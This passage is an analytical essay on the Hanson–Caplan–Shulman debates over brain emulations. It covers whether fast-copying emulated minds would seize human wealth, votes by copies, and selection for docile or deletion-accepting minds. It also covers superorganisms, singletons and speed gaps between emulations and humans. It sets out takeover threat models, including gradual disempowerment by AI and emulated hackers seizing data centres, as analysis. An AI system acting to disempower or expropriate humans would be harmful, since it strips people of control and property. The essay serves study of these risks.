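Hanson begins his reply to the fear that emulations would seize human wealth with groups that could already rob others but don't. In 1994 he asked what would happen if our children took over and refused to repay their student loans or fund pensions. In another of his examples, short people could kill all the tall people tonight. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows who would be next. If blond people were the target the following week, many of the killers would be among the victims.

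The Age of Em argues that emulations would have reason to respect human property. Working emulations would rely on contracts, banks and courts to protect their own savings, and many would expect to retire. Seizing human assets would weaken those institutions. Humans would also have natural allies in retired emulations, who would run slowly, live on savings and depend on younger, faster workers to leave them alone.

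Hanson recognises that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Neighbouring countries go to war, and slaves and segregated classes rebel. He therefore advises integrating emulations as fully as possible, letting them live and work with ordinary people and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the oceans, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. A light tax on copies fits this advice, unless emulations see it as tribute to idle humans.

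David Brin, a science fiction writer who commented on the exchange with Hughes, wanted to discuss rights for simulated people only after their work had saved the Earth and given every real child enough to eat. On Hanson's account, that order is dangerous because it would create a segregated class of workers with a grievance while they were becoming more numerous and powerful.

Owners might have a financial motive to take the same risk. In Econlib, Caplan argues that terror effectively motivates workers who can't quit, even for complex tasks, and points to the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb under threat of death. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour, and that the world's most productive people have different motives. If Caplan is right about productivity, competition would push owners towards the treatment most likely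 to cause a revolt. Caplan expects no revolt only because he expects employers to choose docile people to copy.

Full integration would also be difficult in the world Hanson describes, where typical emulations rarely talk to humans and would have few human friends after a subjective century. The argument would then depend mostly on shared institutions, but humans and emulations might come to use separate ones, since courts that suited fast emulations would be far too quick for humans.

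Shared institutions give emulations a reason to hesitate before seizing human wealth, but that reason weakens as human owners become easier to identify and treat separately. If short people took the property of the tall, they wouldn't know who would be next, but emulations could pass a law that applied only to owners with living brains. Governments have sometimes seized the wealth of one distinct group without threatening property in general. Henry VIII took the lands of England's monasteries in the 1530s, and many landowners were glad to buy them. Humans in Hanson's scenario would be similarly easy to identify, and rich in land.

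### Forty generations in a year

Caplan's main objection, made in Econlib, is that emulations would live through millennia in a calendar year. He argues that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent.

His figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk comes to about 18 per cent. But his point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose the risk is only 0.1 per cent per generation, low enough that most people would call the arrangement secure. The chance of at least one expropriation after *n* generations is

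1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A generation of emulations lasts 25 subjective years, which takes nine calendar days. The risk that emulations will have seized human property is about 4 per cent after one calendar year, or 40 generations, and about 63 per cent after 25 calendar years, or 1,000 generations. A human who is 40 when emulations arrive would probably lose her property before she turned 65, even though any single generation would be unlikely to seize it.

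Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias that Caplan had read too much reassurance into his words. He expects the era to last only a year or two and says little about what follows, and "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan answered in Econlib that his own argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out one year in, and asked what was wrong with it. Even on Caplan's figure of 40 per cent, humans would more likely than not survive the first year, though probably not the second. But Hanson concedes a lot in his reply, since someone who hopes to live another forty years needs a retirement plan that offers more than reasonable hope for a year or two.

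If the calculation has a flaw, it is the assumption that generations are independent. Under that assumption, peace through the previous 500 generations would not change the estimated risk for the next. But the main uncertainty may be about facts that stay the same across generations, such as whether robbing humans would damage institutions that emulations need.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the institutions are stable and will never fail, and a 10 per cent chance that they are fragile and have a 1 per cent risk of failing in each generation. The risk for the first generation is again 0.1 per cent. After 1,000 generations, though, the total risk is about 10 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent that a constant risk of 0.1 per cent would give. Fragile institutions would almost certainly have failed by then, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that the institutions are fragile.

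The estimate could also be too low. Caplan argues in Bet On It that the risk would probably rise, because emulations would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their own generations. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent per generation and grew by a twentieth with each one, the total risk over the first calendar year would be about 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if it stayed constant.

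Both calculations also measure danger in subjective time. That makes sense for changes in loyalty and culture, which depend on how much experience people accumulate, but less sense for moving armies or building factories, which take physical time however fast the planners think. Caplan has shown that a small risk per generation isn't enough for safety over a human lifetime. Humans would need institutions that kept the risk close to zero or made it fall over time.

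### Votes when voters can copy themselves

Voting might not protect humans' property if people could copy themselves. In 1994 Hanson wrote that "one man, one vote" might then need substantial modification. A party that was 10,000 votes short could make 10,000 copies of a loyal member on the morning of the election.

A voting age wouldn't solve the problem. If the law measured age in subjective time, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would reach 18 in less than a week. If it used calendar time, no copy would be old enough to vote at any point in Hanson's emulation era, which would be the kind of exclusion he warns against.

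Hughes argued that liberal democracy depends on a shared belief in separate, continuous individuals, which copying would undermine. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. With 8 billion humans and a trillion emulations copied from 1,000 people, humans would cast less than 1 per cent of the votes for the chamber of bodies. If each original personality had one vote for the other chamber, humans would outnumber the copied personalities there by 8 million to one.

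Humans could then block any law to confiscate their property, and emulations could block any law to enslave them. This arrangement is promising in principle, but emulations might not tolerate it for long, because a week's debate in the human chamber would feel to them like 19 years. They would also be doing the work, running the computers and probably staffing the police, so the human veto would last only as long as they respected it.

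### Governments that no longer need people

A vote is most secure when the government also needs something from the voters. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If emulations did the work, paid the taxes and served in the army, biological humans would lose all this leverage at once, though they might keep every formal right.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) describes a version of this process involving AI rather than emulations. In this scenario, competition pushes companies to automate their internal work and then to prefer dealing with other automated companies, which can close deals faster. People gradually hand over control even though no one attacks them. The same pressures would apply to a company that could replace its human managers with emulations that run a thousand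 times faster.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the political side of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also about AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Once machines can replace that participation, elections and consumer choice give people less influence. Losing influence in one area also makes losing it in another more likely. For example, a company that no longer needs human workers can spend its profits on lobbying and change the laws that protect human owners.

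Owning wealth would give humans some influence over governments, as it does today for rich people who don't work. But this influence depends on relative wealth, and the human share of wealth could fall below 1 per cent even while humans kept getting richer. Humans would therefore have the most power to shape the rules at the beginning, when their property would seem safest.

Some governments look after their citizens even when they could do without their taxes. Norway earns a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains a democracy with a generous welfare state. But its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders. No state has yet needed nothing from its citizens, so we don't know whether such institutions would survive in one that did.

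Unlike a state that relied on AI, a state that relied on emulated workers would still depend on people, at least if emulations are people. Those workers could strike or demand the vote, which would give them the leverage that biological humans had lost. Biological humans would then be safe only if emulations still cared enough about them to use that leverage on their behalf.

### Conflict and computer security

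In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military consequences of uploading, apart from the general danger of sudden change. A soldier with a recent backup needn't fear death, but Hanson regarded this as another case of cheaper labour, with no obvious effect on the balance between attack and defence.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners of computing power can enforce their property rights, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

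Theft would be a greater threat with emulations than it is today, because an emulated hacker who took over a data centre could fill it with copies of herself, all as skilled as she is, and use them to attack the next one. Human retirees would be very vulnerable, since most of their wealth would consist of data centres and of shares and bank balances that exist only as computer records.

Emulations would have their own reasons to want secure computers. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might torture millions of copies into working as slaves. Humans and emulations would so share an interest in strong security, which is probably more dependable than friendship between groups that live at such different speeds.

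Eckersley and Sandberg's policy advice also depends on whether operators can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If they can, developing the technology openly appears safer. If deep insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software because they see some reason to think good security is achievable.

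They also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while processors are still slow enough for its effects to be gradual. Hanson argued in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. A slower start would give people more time to buy assets and governments more time to write laws. But people would also have to face emulations with the security, insurance and voting rules that already existed, and no country has yet adopted rules for voters who can copy themselves.

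## How emulated minds could come to differ from humans

An emulation starts with the whole mind of the person scanned, so at first it wants what that person wanted. Four things could still make the population of emulations differ from humanity. The people scanned might be unusual. Some emulations might make far more copies of themselves than others. Individual emulations might change as they get used to having copies, running fast and living in virtual surroundings. Someone might also edit them. The choice of whom to scan and differences in copying can transform the population without changing any individual mind, so evidence that adults rarely change their characters doesn't rule out a population very different from humanity.

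### Whom to scan

The choice of whom to scan could make emulated minds differ from the human population from the start. In 1994 Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing upload. People scanned later would have to compete with minds that had more experience and a proven record. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, expected companies to pay for most of the first uploads, because uploads would become profitable well before most individuals could afford a scan that left their brains intact.

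Companies would presumably choose whom to scan by earning power. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, expects the first scans to be of high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, followed soon by the most promising young children. Because scanning would destroy the brain, the healthy adults who volunteered would mostly be people who believed they would survive as the emulation, or didn't much mind if they didn't. Hanson also suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Either way, the people scanned would tend to have unusual views about survival, which would make it easier for their copies to accept an early end.

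Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, would choose the first person to upload based on character. They compare the choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves", because they assume that an emulation will inevitably become superintelligent. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is compassionate, happy with life and little interested in power. They would exclude the research team and their relatives, and anyone with a conviction for violent crime, a significant brain injury or certain psychiatric diagnoses. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, since people can present themselves well on a form. They would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, to reduce the danger if one behaved badly.

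The choice of whom to scan first matters even if emulations never become superintelligent, because that person could have millions of copies. But a careful public project controls only its own scans. If a rival company later scans someone who is less kind but earns more, that person's copies could soon outnumber the first volunteer's.

### Which minds make the most copies

Suppose 1 per cent of emulations belong to a type that doubles in number every month, perhaps because they accept lower pay, while the other 99 per cent grow by half each month. After *n* months the faster type's share of the population is

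2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99 × 1.5ⁿ).

| Months | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 18 | 64% |
| 24 | 91% |

No emulation in this example has changed its values, and even the slower type has grown nearly 17,000-fold. But the result depends heavily on the size of the gap in growth rates. If the faster type gained only 1 per cent a month on the others, it would take more than 38 years to reach half the population. In an era lasting a year or two, selection would therefore act mainly on traits that make a large difference to how often emulations copy themselves.

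In a 1994 paper, Hanson explains why such large differences might exist. In biological families, values change slowly under selection because generations are long and children often reject what their parents believe. A copy takes no time to raise and starts with all the original's values. As in the example of the contract lawyers, falling wages would leave only the most willing uploads making copies, and their values would soon dominate.

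Investors would speed this up. They would want repayment of the money they lend to start a copy, so they would look for capable people with extreme or "pliable" values. But copying can only multiply values that some scanned person already has. Hanson thinks that once copies of the most willing volunteers fill the economy, further change can come only as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

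Hanson also expects selection to change attitudes to death, so that successful lineages regard the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party. Suppose it costs $1,000 to run a copy on a risky project that has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. If the project fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Most people might refuse to start a copy on those terms, but a lineage that starts a thousand of them spends $1 million and can expect to earn $2 million, while about 900 of the copies end.

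That attitude still allows for caution about some risks. In a footnote, Hanson argues that values should become roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods, so each doubling of wealth counts equally and losing everything is intolerable. A lineage can lose 900 copies in separate gambles and still prosper, but it can't recover if it stakes everything it owns on one bet and loses.

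The desire to raise children may be the hardest to change because it is so deeply ingrained. Early emulation technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Hanson thinks children would be a poor investment even with later technology, since adults can supply new perspectives more cheaply. This is compatible with his later prediction that companies would scan promising children, because one child's training could serve a huge number of copies. Most emulations would still have no children of their own. Selection would discourage spending money on children without necessarily removing the desire for them.

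Over many generations of copies, Hanson expects the lineages that earn the best long-term return on everything they buy, including copies, skills and leisure, to outgrow the others. People who are reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, and eventually so would people who copy themselves wildly because they like the company. A lineage that invests well and grows by 10 per cent a month would be almost ten times its original size after two years, while one that spends too much on extra copies and grows by 5 per cent a month would be only about three times its original size. Hanson therefore expects emulations to give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves, though he doesn't predict that they will become as poor as possible. Whether they would also lose consciousness or enjoyment is a separate question.

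### Whether employers would copy the most obedient people

Hanson predicts how emulations would behave largely from how humans behave in similar situations. In Econlib, Caplan objects that this method fails if only a tiny, hand-picked group is copied. He asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. The objection can reverse some forecasts. For example, Hanson thinks nations might merge as emulations crowd into a few enormous cities. Caplan answers in *Hanson's Predictions* that robot-like emulations might produce free-trade zones but not national mergers.

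Caplan (2016) later explained in more detail why he expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. At first, biological humans would decide out of self-interest which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up to. An owner who doesn't know how much a worker can do risks punishing people for missing impossible targets, but an owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved and hold all later copies to that standard. In another post that year, Caplan added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them.

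Hanson agrees that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but he doubts this would make them incomprehensible. He points out in Overcoming Bias that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Employees in rich countries also accept more open ranking and control at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians can still understand these people by analogy with people they know.

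Hanson also questions whether docile people are especially productive. In the standard five-factor description of personality, he found docility listed under passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness and negatively with openness. Of these, he thinks only agreeableness helps in most jobs. Slave owners have used close control and pain mainly for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. When a job needed judgement or attention, they often gave slaves more discretion and a share of what they earned. Most emulation jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects debt to be at least as useful to investors as ownership.

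Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some statements in Hanson's survey of slavery "simply wrong". Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third in the slave states. The argument about personality and complex work doesn't depend on that figure.

Destructive scanning is a stronger obstacle to Caplan's scenario, at least early on. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias that either the first people scanned regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. But a promise to treat the first volunteers decently might not last. Hanson concedes that if slavery is legal, a single enslaved emulation who is good at the work could be copied to fill every slave's job.

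A commenter on Hanson's blog argued that employers wouldn't save on wages by choosing docile emulations, because every emulation must accept the market wage or not exist. That answers the argument about wages, but not Caplan's point about the cost of control. In the invented example used earlier, an emulation's work is worth $3,510 a year. If an owner has to spend $100 a year watching a restless worker, a worker who needs no watching saves nearly 3 per cent of the work's value, which matters a great deal when competition has removed most of the profit.

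Obedient workers would be at a disadvantage if they ran much faster than their owners, though. Replying to Caplan, Peter McCluskey calculated that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Top managers might do millennia of work between inspections, so a manager who waited for instructions would lose to one who used her own judgement.

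Caplan's argument that emulations would be docile is most convincing for work that an owner can specify in advance and check afterwards. For managers, inventors and negotiators, employers would have reason to copy people with ambition and independent judgement. Emulations might then differ by occupation more than human workers do. Caplan is right that these emulations would be unlike the average human, but he hasn't shown that all of them would be docile.

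### Groups whose members accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicts that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, a term biologists also use for colonies of social insects.

Shulman notes that people's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A firm could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the firm could take new snapshots once the emulation had absorbed the necessary information. Emulations who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion, while members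 of a superorganism would accept it.

Deletion would also let a firm improve its workers by experiment. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the most successful to start the next generation and delete the rest. It could also edit the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these edits would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but the firm would keep the occasional improvement. These gains could accumulate, whereas working only at peak alertness might raise output just once.

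The same procedure could make copies easier to trust. Testers could put copies of a saved emulation through staged temptations and inspect the software as it ran. Every new copy would start with the loyalties the testers had observed. Each copy would agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, to stop those loyalties from drifting.

Shulman thinks people with suitable attitudes already exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological connections matter in survival, rather than strict identity. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person would survive if their body were destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere. Shulman notes that this question was about a person's successor, while members of a superorganism would also need to care about copies that already existed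 alongside them. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to make them care about one another, since she would value them all equally.

Once some groups had these attitudes, an unregulated market would spread them. Suppose an emulation who refuses deletion pays $3,000 a year for hardware and earns $3,510. If a superorganism can do the same work for $2,000, the price falls and the independent emulation can no longer pay for its hardware. A superorganism could also protect its training methods without patents, because its members would not make so many copies that they destroyed their own profits.

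Regulation in one country might not prevent this, because if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon dominate one that banned them. Shulman adds that such a country might be more willing to go to war. Individuals who valued their own lives would be horrified by an attack that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of their own population. A superorganism could replace its lost members on captured hardware and regard the deaths as ordinary turnover.

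Being able to produce huge numbers of people with the same stable values would also make it easier to create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top that nobody can successfully challenge. Copies of one trusted official could staff an entire police force and civil service, and watch every resident if necessary. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Shulman considers permanent tyranny an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

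Shulman thinks rival states might also benefit. Two governments that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology by sending joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side. The teams could be limited to short public messages and regularly reset to saved states, so that neither side could use them to steal military secrets. Such treaties might limit the competition that would otherwise push emulations towards risky experiments on their own minds. Shulman also suggests choosing and testing early emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms they formed would have benevolent values.

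### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that people who share values can coordinate better, but thinks Shulman exaggerates the benefit and underestimates how hard it is to achieve shared values. Even people with identical aims can coordinate badly. A single brain usually has more unified values than a family or a species, and the members of a team or firm share more values than the citizens of a nation. Hanson takes this as evidence that values get harder to share as a group grows.

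He doubts that a mind keeps its values in a small file that every copy can share. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and someone would have to pay to detect and correct the differences. Starting every worker from one central emulation would avoid that problem but slow innovation. There may be no way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than that job's specialist.

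Hanson thinks genetic and cultural evolution has already made people well suited to loyal teams. Making them even better suited would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

He argues that most of the gains Shulman describes need only property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Selection would then favour people who peacefully accept such terms, which is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would add little cost.

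In a note added later, Hanson conceded that workers in a trade would find it somewhat easier to agree on values if they were all copies of one intensely trained emulation. He saw no reason for that to produce unity across a whole civilisation.

Contracts seem a good answer to Shulman's argument about productivity. Whoever controls the hardware can stop a copy whose time is up, so a firm could enforce the agreement without the copy's devotion, though a copy that didn't resent the ending might work better. Contracts are a weaker answer to his argument about war and treaties, because hostile states have no shared court to enforce them. Shulman's proposal for regular snapshots partly answers the objection about innovation, since each trade could update its own template. But the templates would then drift apart, leaving many superorganisms of moderate size and no obvious way to unite them.

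The two agree that selection would favour people who can accept the deletion of a copy. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work even without superorganisms. It is therefore safer to predict that emulated minds would be relaxed about deletion than that they would be devoted to their clans.

### Living as an emulation

Emulations would adapt in subjective time, so biological humans might see a fast emulation's character change greatly from one season to the next. Loss of flexibility would eventually make workers retire, and Hanson warned in 1994 that uploads might also go mad in some unknown way after a few hundred or thousand subjective years.

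Robin Hanson imagined that some emulations would try to keep familiar surroundings, living as tiny beings among miniature trees and houses under an artificial sun that rose about 260 times a day, while other emulations would reject the familiar altogether. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects employers to copy especially successful teams whole, as many times as they need. Each copy would then start life among colleagues it already knew.

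Hanson thought that an upload with a million near-duplicates would try hard to be different from them, even in its values. He supported this by saying that identical twins who live together differ from each other much more than twins reared apart, but he gave no source. The best-known research, the Minnesota twin study, instead reported in 1990 that identical twins reared apart were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as those reared together.

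Twin studies suggest that growing up in one ordinary family rather than another has a limited effect on adult personality. We can infer much less from them about copies, because twins share genes but not memories, while copies would have the same past up to the moment they separated. An emulation might also have a million copies or live for 300 years, and no twin study covers those conditions.

Crews who spend a winter in Antarctica or months in a submarine provide some evidence about the effects of confinement with the same few people. These crews are screened volunteers, though, and they expect to go home. Their experience can help employers anticipate boredom and conflict over a year, but it doesn't show how a century of the same life would affect someone.

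Migration lasts longer, and many migrants adopt some of their new country's values while keeping some of their old ones for life. Comparing them with people who stayed can mislead, because those who choose to emigrate may have been different from the start. Migrants also move between human societies, keep the same bodies, and still expect to die.

### Editing minds

Precise changes to an emulation's loyalty or ambition would require better brain science, which is why The Age of Em allows for only a few tweaks. But crude changes, such as imitating a drug's effect throughout the brain, would be possible from the beginning.

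Trial and error might pay well if hardware were cheap. At $3,000 a year, an emulation costs about 34 cents an hour to run. Suppose one random change in a million is useful, and testing each takes ten subjective hours. A million tests would cost about $3.4 million. If the useful change raised output by 1 per cent across a clan of a million workers, each producing $3,510 a year, it would be worth about $35 million annually.

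The financial case leaves out the suffering of the copies used in failed tests. A ten-hour test could also easily miss a slow loss of patience or loyalty. Testing for such changes would take subjective years and cost far more, although fast emulations could finish within calendar days. Shulman fears that competition would force firms to adopt changes that raised output even at the risk of insanity or altered values. Hanson hoped that ordinary human variety would make drugs and torture unnecessary, but thought someone would use them if they worked.

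### The case for continuity

An emulation would start out far more human than any designed machine, which works against all these pressures. It would remember a childhood and have the original person's sense of humour and opinions about relatives. Hanson says you would have to convince it that it was an emulation, because its last memory would be of being the human. Adults also tend to keep their personalities. When psychologists retest people after several years, those who were unusually anxious or sociable usually still are.

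Such studies cover decades at most, and small changes could accumulate over a longer life. If measurements of a trait taken ten years apart have a correlation of 0.95, and the changes in each decade are independent, the correlation would fall to about 0.60 after a century and 0.08 after 500 years. Some parts of character may never drift that far, but human lives are too short for psychologists to test this.

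Backups could prevent most of this drift. *Reason* reports that Hanson expects firms to start using copies near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of around 50. If firms replaced each copy after 30 years of work with a new one from the same saved state, no worker would ever be older than 80. Firms would have to retrain each new copy in whatever the last one had learned. Backups would also let an emulation undo an unwelcome edit, provided it controlled its own files and still wanted to change back.

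Even if individual emulations stayed stable, the population could still change. An employer can select very narrowly without ending up with people who seem alien, as NASA did with its early astronauts. According to Feygin and colleagues, they were volunteers with long experience of high-performance aircraft and training in science or engineering, and NASA later set an age limit of 34. But each new group of astronauts came from the general public, while new emulations would mostly be copies of emulations who had already succeeded. A clan that restored itself from the same backup every year could keep its human character indefinitely, but only while its members could earn enough to pay for their hardware.

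## Whether different minds would neglect human interests

Emulated minds could change a great deal and still treat humans well. Ann, the emulated lawyer, might stop minding when her short-lived copies end, lose any wish for children and grow bored by forests, but none of this would give her a reason to harm her brother. Such changes would lead emulations to neglect humans only if they removed whatever motives had made emulations look after human interests, and if nothing else, such as law or profit, led them to do so.

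Neglect also differs from hostility, and it can have more than one cause. Suppose a city of emulations builds a cooling plant that heats a river and kills the fish that a human town lives on. Hostile emulations would have wanted the town gone. Indifferent ones would have known about the fish and decided that a cleaner design cost too much. Well-meaning ones might never have found out that anyone fished there. If the townspeople took three weeks to complain, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have experienced 57 years in that time, and the plant's designers might well have retired.

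A heavy fine could persuade indifferent emulations to consider human interests, while ignorant ones would need someone to tell them about those interests in time. Humans would need allies or force against hostile ones.

### Parents, settlers and animals

Adult children often differ from their parents in politics, religion and taste, but most still help when the parents grow frail. Parents and children share decades of memories, and the children's friends would think badly of them if they did nothing. Few people, though, do anything for more distant older relatives, such as a great-grandparent's surviving cousins.

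Hanson likes to compare humans in a world of emulations to retirees. According to Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, he gave a talk to about 70 retired people, who quickly saw the similarity. But many of them thought that only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking what they own. Hanson believes that economic reasons for respecting property matter too. If his audience was right, human safety would depend on whether emulations kept that empathy.

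Having the same kind of brain as the settlers who displaced them did little to protect indigenous peoples. By 1830 the Cherokee of the American South-East had a written constitution, a newspaper and farms much like their neighbours'. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The army removed most of them anyway in 1838, and thousands died. Settlers wanted the land, and some of it held gold. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, note that history is full of atrocities in which people harmed outsiders to benefit their own group. Emulations would at first want little land, so they would have less of the settlers' main motive, but that could change if they ran short of sites, energy or materials.

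Animals' minds differ from ours much more than an emulation's would. Yet people treat pigs and dogs very differently, although the two are about equally clever. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, as well as rats and mice, the species researchers use most. Most people who buy cheap meat have nothing against chickens, but they benefit from a system whose effects they rarely see.

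In these cases, the stronger group's behavior is easier to predict from what it stands to gain, and from whether its members know anyone in the weaker group personally, than from how different the minds are. Unlike chickens, humans could explain what they wanted, but this would help only if emulations had time to listen.

### When an hour takes six weeks

Suppose Ann is an emulation who runs at 1,000 times human speed, and her brother Ben is still biological. If she talks to him at that speed, an hour together takes about 42 of her days. She could slow down to his speed so that it felt like an hour, but her colleagues, still running fast, would live through six weeks without her, and she would not be paid for that time.

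Letters would suit them better. If Ben spends three hours writing one, Ann waits about four months, almost as long as a letter once took to sail from London to Calcutta. Families kept in touch that way for decades. The East India Company's directors also sent their orders by letter, and they had great trouble controlling their employees in India.

Copying would strain the relationship further. If Ann's clan had 10,000 members, all of them would remember growing up with Ben, but giving each of them one hour per calendar year would take him 10,000 hours, and a year has only 8,760. In a clan of a million, each member could have only about half a minute with him every thousand subjective years, even if he never slept.

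To a fast emulation, a daily human newspaper would seem to come out every 2.7 years. A human who read the emulations' news each morning would have 2.7 years of events to catch up on. Good editors could condense the news, but she would learn of most decisions long after anyone could change them.

Negotiation would be just as lopsided. If a human asked for five minutes to think, the other side would have three and a half days to consult lawyers and prepare for every likely answer. Humans could hire emulated negotiators of their own, but they couldn't supervise them closely. A witness with a fresh memory of signing an agreement would be easier to find than today, because an emulation could store a copy of herself on the day she signed and start it whenever a dispute arose.

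The same method could preserve friendships. A copy of Ann that ran only during Ben's visits would know him as well as ever, and storing it between visits would cost very little. But it would know almost nothing about its clan's current affairs and have little influence over them.

Slow emulations could relay messages from humans to faster emulations through the common speeds Hanson describes, each about eight times the one below. If a human spoke for ten minutes to an emulation running eight times faster, the speech would last 80 minutes for her. She could then repeat it in ten of her own minutes to a second emulation eight times faster than herself, who could repeat it the same way to a third. The message would reach the third, running 512 times faster than a human, less than twelve minutes after the human began to speak.

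Each retelling could lose or distort something, and the go-betweens would have their own interests. The review in Reason suggests that fast and slow emulations might come into conflict, and humans would then be relying on one side. Go-betweens can inform a listener who doesn't know about human interests, but they can't make an indifferent listener care.

The gap in speed might also grow. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) finds that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed, and uses the term "time compression" for the effect of ever-faster automated processes on the world.

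### Which reasons for caring would last

One condition of Hanson's hope that emulations would spare human retirees, in a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, is that emulations "retain many direct social ties to ordinary humans". This looks hard to meet because Ben has so little time to go round. If it isn't met, emulations' other reasons to care about humans would have to survive many rounds of copying and selection.

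Memories of human life would probably survive best. Every copy starts with them, and a firm that keeps restarting its workers from the same backup keeps those memories fresh. They also use almost no resources, so competition gives nobody much reason to remove them. But an emulation could remember a human childhood without caring about humans now, just as many people remember their old school fondly but never donate to it.

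If the emulation era lasted two calendar years, most living relatives of the people scanned would still be alive at its end. But attachment to relatives takes up working time, and employers might avoid copying anyone worried about a sick parent. Caplan, who pictures emulations as robot-like workers, calls talk of their love lives silly (Econlib, 2016). Such workers' lack of attachments would be less dangerous than it sounds if humans stayed in charge of them.

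Emulations could keep a custom of respecting their human origins if it cost them little. Suppose half of all emulation wealth belongs to clans that give humans a fixed share of each month's gains, and the other half to clans that give nothing. Without gifts, both groups' wealth would double every month.

| Share of gains given to humans | Generous clans' share of wealth after 2 years | After 10 years |
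|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 35% |
| 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 20% | 7% | almost nothing |

Clans that gave humans 1 per cent would lose little ground during an era of a year or two, and there would be so few humans that they could live in luxury on the gifts. A clan would soon lose its influence if it gave 20 per cent. Mild goodwill across the whole population would therefore help humans more than great devotion from a few clans.

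Emulations might respect humans in ways that don't help them, just as people can honour their ancestors with statues. They might also look down on human attitudes. According to Reason's review, Hanson suggests that people like the reviewer could "be mocked for their squeamishness regarding em death".

Retired emulations would have a more practical reason to protect humans, since they too would live on savings. *Futurist Cinema* quotes Hanson admitting a weakness in his comparison with today's retirees, because workers now expect to grow old but emulations don't expect to become human. He also told Klein that retired emulations and humans would both care greatly about what came after the emulation era.

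Selection could not easily remove this reason, because each generation of workers would rediscover it as retirement approached. But it applies only to interests that humans and retired emulations share. Retired emulations would want safe bank accounts and honest courts, but they wouldn't need clean air, farmland or fish.

### Whether a human mind is a safe one

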